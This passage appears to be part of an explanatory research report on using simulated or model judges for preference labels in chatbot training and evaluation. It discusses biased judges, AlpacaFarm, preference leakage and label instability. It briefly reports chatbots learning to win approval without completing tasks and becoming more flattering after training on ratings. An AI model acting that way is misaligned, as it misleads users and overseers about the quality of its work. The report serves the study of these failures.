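Now suppose the judge is still right 70% of the time, but every error turns a preference for A into one for B. The judge's accuracy is the same as before, but B now receives 70% of the labels, and training the reward model on more of them will only make it favor B more reliably.

The ChatGPT study shows an error of this kind. GPT-5.2 chose the answer with memory in 67.2% of pairs, while the users chose it in 45.0%. A Bradley–Terry model whose only input was which answer used memory would score that answer 0.20 points lower than the other if trained on the users' choices, but 0.72 points higher if trained on GPT-5.2's. A chatbot trained on the scores from GPT-5.2's choices would learn to bring up stored facts more often.

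Errors that cancel out across a population can also repeat throughout one person's labels. If a simulated judge wrongly labels Ana as preferring long answers and Ben as preferring short ones, its average across the two may be right, but a model personalised for Ana will learn the same mistake from every label.

Training can make such errors worse, because it pushes the chatbot toward whatever scores highly. According to *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026), the impact of an imperfect reward grows exponentially as the developer relaxes the penalty for drifting from the original model. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) describes how a simulated user who agrees with the chatbot's mistakes during a conversation rewards those mistakes, so the chatbot can learn to win approval without completing the task.

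### Training and grading with the same simulated users

A developer may not notice that a chatbot has learned simulated users' biases if simulated users also grade it. If they prefer long answers, a chatbot trained on their labels learns to write long answers and then gets higher grades for them. Testing on new questions doesn't reveal the problem, since the graders prefer long answers there too.

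AlpacaFarm is a clear example because it also used paid human graders for some of the chatbots. The table shows how often graders preferred each chatbot's answers to those of an older OpenAI model.

| Source of the preference labels | Simulated graders | Human graders |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 36.7% | 44% |
| 13 simulated annotators, with 25% of labels reversed | 46.8% | 43% |
| GPT-4 with a single prompt | – | 50% |
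| Crowdworkers | – | 55% |

Training on simulated labels raised the chatbot's score with simulated graders by ten points, but people saw no improvement. The reversed labels and the differences between annotators probably contributed to this gap, since the more consistent GPT-4 labels did produce a better chatbot. But crowdworkers were also inconsistent, and their labels worked best.

The simulation was much better at comparing training methods. Its ranking of methods and existing models correlated at 0.98 with the ranking from human labels and human graders. A developer could therefore use simulated labels to choose a method and then train the final chatbot on human labels. Dubois and colleagues designed AlpacaFarm for this purpose.

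Using a different model as the grader may not be enough. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained small "student" models on answers written by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3, then had the same three models judge the students. They compared two judges at a time, measuring the percentage by which each judge's win rate for its own student exceeded the two judges' average for that student. If a student's own judge gave it 60% and the other judge gave it 40%, the excess would be 10/50, or 20%. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the excess averaged 24% with one type of student and 28% with the other. For GPT-4o and Llama, it was close to zero. That could mean that neither judge favoured its own student, but two judges with the same bias would also score zero, and only human graders can tell these cases apart.

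Simulated labels can still produce a chatbot that people like. In *FSPO*, Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025) generated over a million of them to train a small model to adapt to a user after seeing a few of that user's choices. Simulated users preferred its answers to the original model's 82.6% of the time, and 50 real people did so 68.2% of the time. The simulated users' rate was nearly twice as far above 50%, the rate expected if users had no preference.

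One reason may be that the simulated users had unusually definite tastes. When a persona's description didn't settle which answer it should prefer, GPT-4o could choose at random and add a detail to the description that justified the choice. This reduced the labels' uncertainty from about that of a 66–34 choice to about that of a 97–3 choice. The researchers also dropped pairs on which the simulated judge's choice changed when the order of the answers was reversed. Both steps make training easier, but real users remain undecided about some answers.

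### Individual or pooled preferences

The human test of FSPO did not include a chatbot trained on everyone's pooled preferences, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from adapting to individuals. Kirk and colleagues made that comparison in PRISM-X, using real people's ratings as training labels and the same people as graders. Their personalized chatbot used a short numerical code learned for each participant and placed before that participant's message.

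| Chatbot | Chosen as best first reply | Rating out of 100, compared with generic | Weekly price people would pay, compared with generic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on all ratings and adapted to the individual | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Trained on all ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Generic | 22.0% | 0 | 0 |
| Personal facts in the instructions | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

Pooled training achieved three quarters of the improvement in ratings. Adapting to the individual added 1.5 points, and its advantage in first choices was borderline statistically significant. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the pooled model may already have adapted to people through the subjects they raised, since people who ask similar questions may like similar answers. The chatbots were also small, and a different method might get more out of individual ratings. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) cites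 other studies, some in which personalised methods did better and some in which ordinary ones did as well or better.

This result is partly encouraging for a developer considering simulated labels. If most of the benefit comes from preferences that people share, the labels can be wrong about individuals as long as the errors aren't shared across labels. But if a person's own ratings add so little, simulating those ratings is unlikely to add much more with the same method.

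Human labels can also teach models unwelcome behaviour. In PRISM-X, training on ratings made the chatbots more flattering and more likely to act like a friend, and participants gave higher ratings to both behaviours. Human graders who judge a short conversation may therefore approve of behaviour that is bad for users over months.

### Benchmarks with real and simulated users

*PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested the same reward models on real and simulated users. The table shows how often each model correctly predicted which of two answers a user preferred, for users whose earlier choices were in the training data. The paper's own method, also called PerSPL, learns from unlabelled answers as well, so the middle column gives the best personalised method that used only labelled answers.

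| Dataset | Users | Pooled model | Best other personalised method | PerSPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM | Simulated from reward models | 88.8% | 94.6% | 95.7% |
| HelpSteer2 | Simulated from human ratings of answer qualities | 63.0% | 70.7% | 71.6% |
| Reddit summaries | Real | 63.2% | 70.0% | 70.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Real | 80.3% | 81.3% | 83.0% |

Personalisation helped about as much on the Reddit summaries as with simulated users, but much less on Chatbot Arena, where people compared answers to their own questions. The training data for that test included only 19 users, so the one-point gain in the middle column could easily be due to chance. PersonalLLM's users are probably easier to predict because each follows a fixed formula.

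The choice of benchmark can also change which method looks good. VPL, an older personalised method, scored 89.6% on PersonalLLM, slightly above the pooled model, but 64.9% on Chatbot Arena, about 15 points below it. VPL runs on a smaller, older language model, which may explain its poor result on Chatbot Arena. This weakness did not show up on PersonalLLM, but on HelpSteer2, which also has simulated users, VPL scored 3.4 points below the pooled model.

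*Personalized RewardBench* is also partly circular. Gemini 3 Flash wrote each pair of answers, one following a user's listed wishes and the other avoiding them, and the same model then scored highest at telling them apart. In the main test, the models didn't see the user's profile, so their scores came from general features of the answers. Five annotators checked the answers against the listed wishes, but the users never chose between them.

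*Too Good to Be Real?* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) collected 1.17 million answers from Zhihu, Quora and Reddit and ranked them by votes within each question. The study then asked language models to write answers for four levels of popularity. To make an answer more popular, the models added evidence, causal explanations and step-by-step reasoning. Among real answers, those with more votes tended to have more emotion and memorable phrasing, and slightly less explicit reasoning. A rule that predicted the intended popularity of the models' answers did not predict the popularity of real ones, with correlations between −0.04 and −0.10 for the four model families.

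Votes depend on who saw an answer and when, as well as on what people prefer. When the researchers had models remove excess explanation from their answers, people preferred the result to a real answer in 67.4% of comparisons. People may therefore like AI answers better than the voting patterns suggest. Still, a developer who used a model's estimate of popularity as a training label would probably get a chatbot that explains too much.

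### When people have no stable preference

These comparisons treat a person's recorded choice as the truth. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that many human labels shouldn't be treated that way. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions even when they have no opinion. People also form preferences on the spot from whatever comes to mind, and they interpret words such as "helpful" differently.

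Ghafouri and colleagues looked for people in the original PRISM data who had rated the same or nearly the same exchange more than once. In 136 of the 683 pairs of ratings they found, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54. The researchers think the first person had no real preference, while the second may have seen the answer once as balanced and once as evasive.

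Ghafouri and colleagues also examined ratings of how harmful requests to a chatbot were. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. The more consistent half of raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average, so the inconsistency did not average out. This doesn't show that the consistent raters were right, because someone who rates almost everything close to 100 will be very consistent without having thought about any of it. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent raters produces better reward models.

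Ratings of greetings and controversial subjects are also likely to be less stable than choices between a good answer and a bad one. When retested, the ChatGPT users agreed with their earlier choices 73.9% of the time. If all their choices were equally stable, a single choice would match the user's usual one about 85% of the time, and a developer would need about twice as many labels as from perfectly consistent users. If GPT-5.2's errors were also unrelated to the users' departures from their usual choices, its 58.1% agreement with single choices would correspond to about 62% agreement with usual ones. Unstable labels therefore make the judge look somewhat less accurate than it is, but they account for few of its errors.

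A developer can reduce the problem by letting people say that they have no preference and by repeating some questions later. The developer should report the judge's accuracy both on all choices and on the choices that people repeat. The second figure is more informative, but repeated choices are probably also easier to predict. Replacing people whose answers change with a steadier simulation would not solve the problem. A model might give the reply to "Hello" the same rating every time, but training on that rating would teach the chatbot a preference that the person never had.
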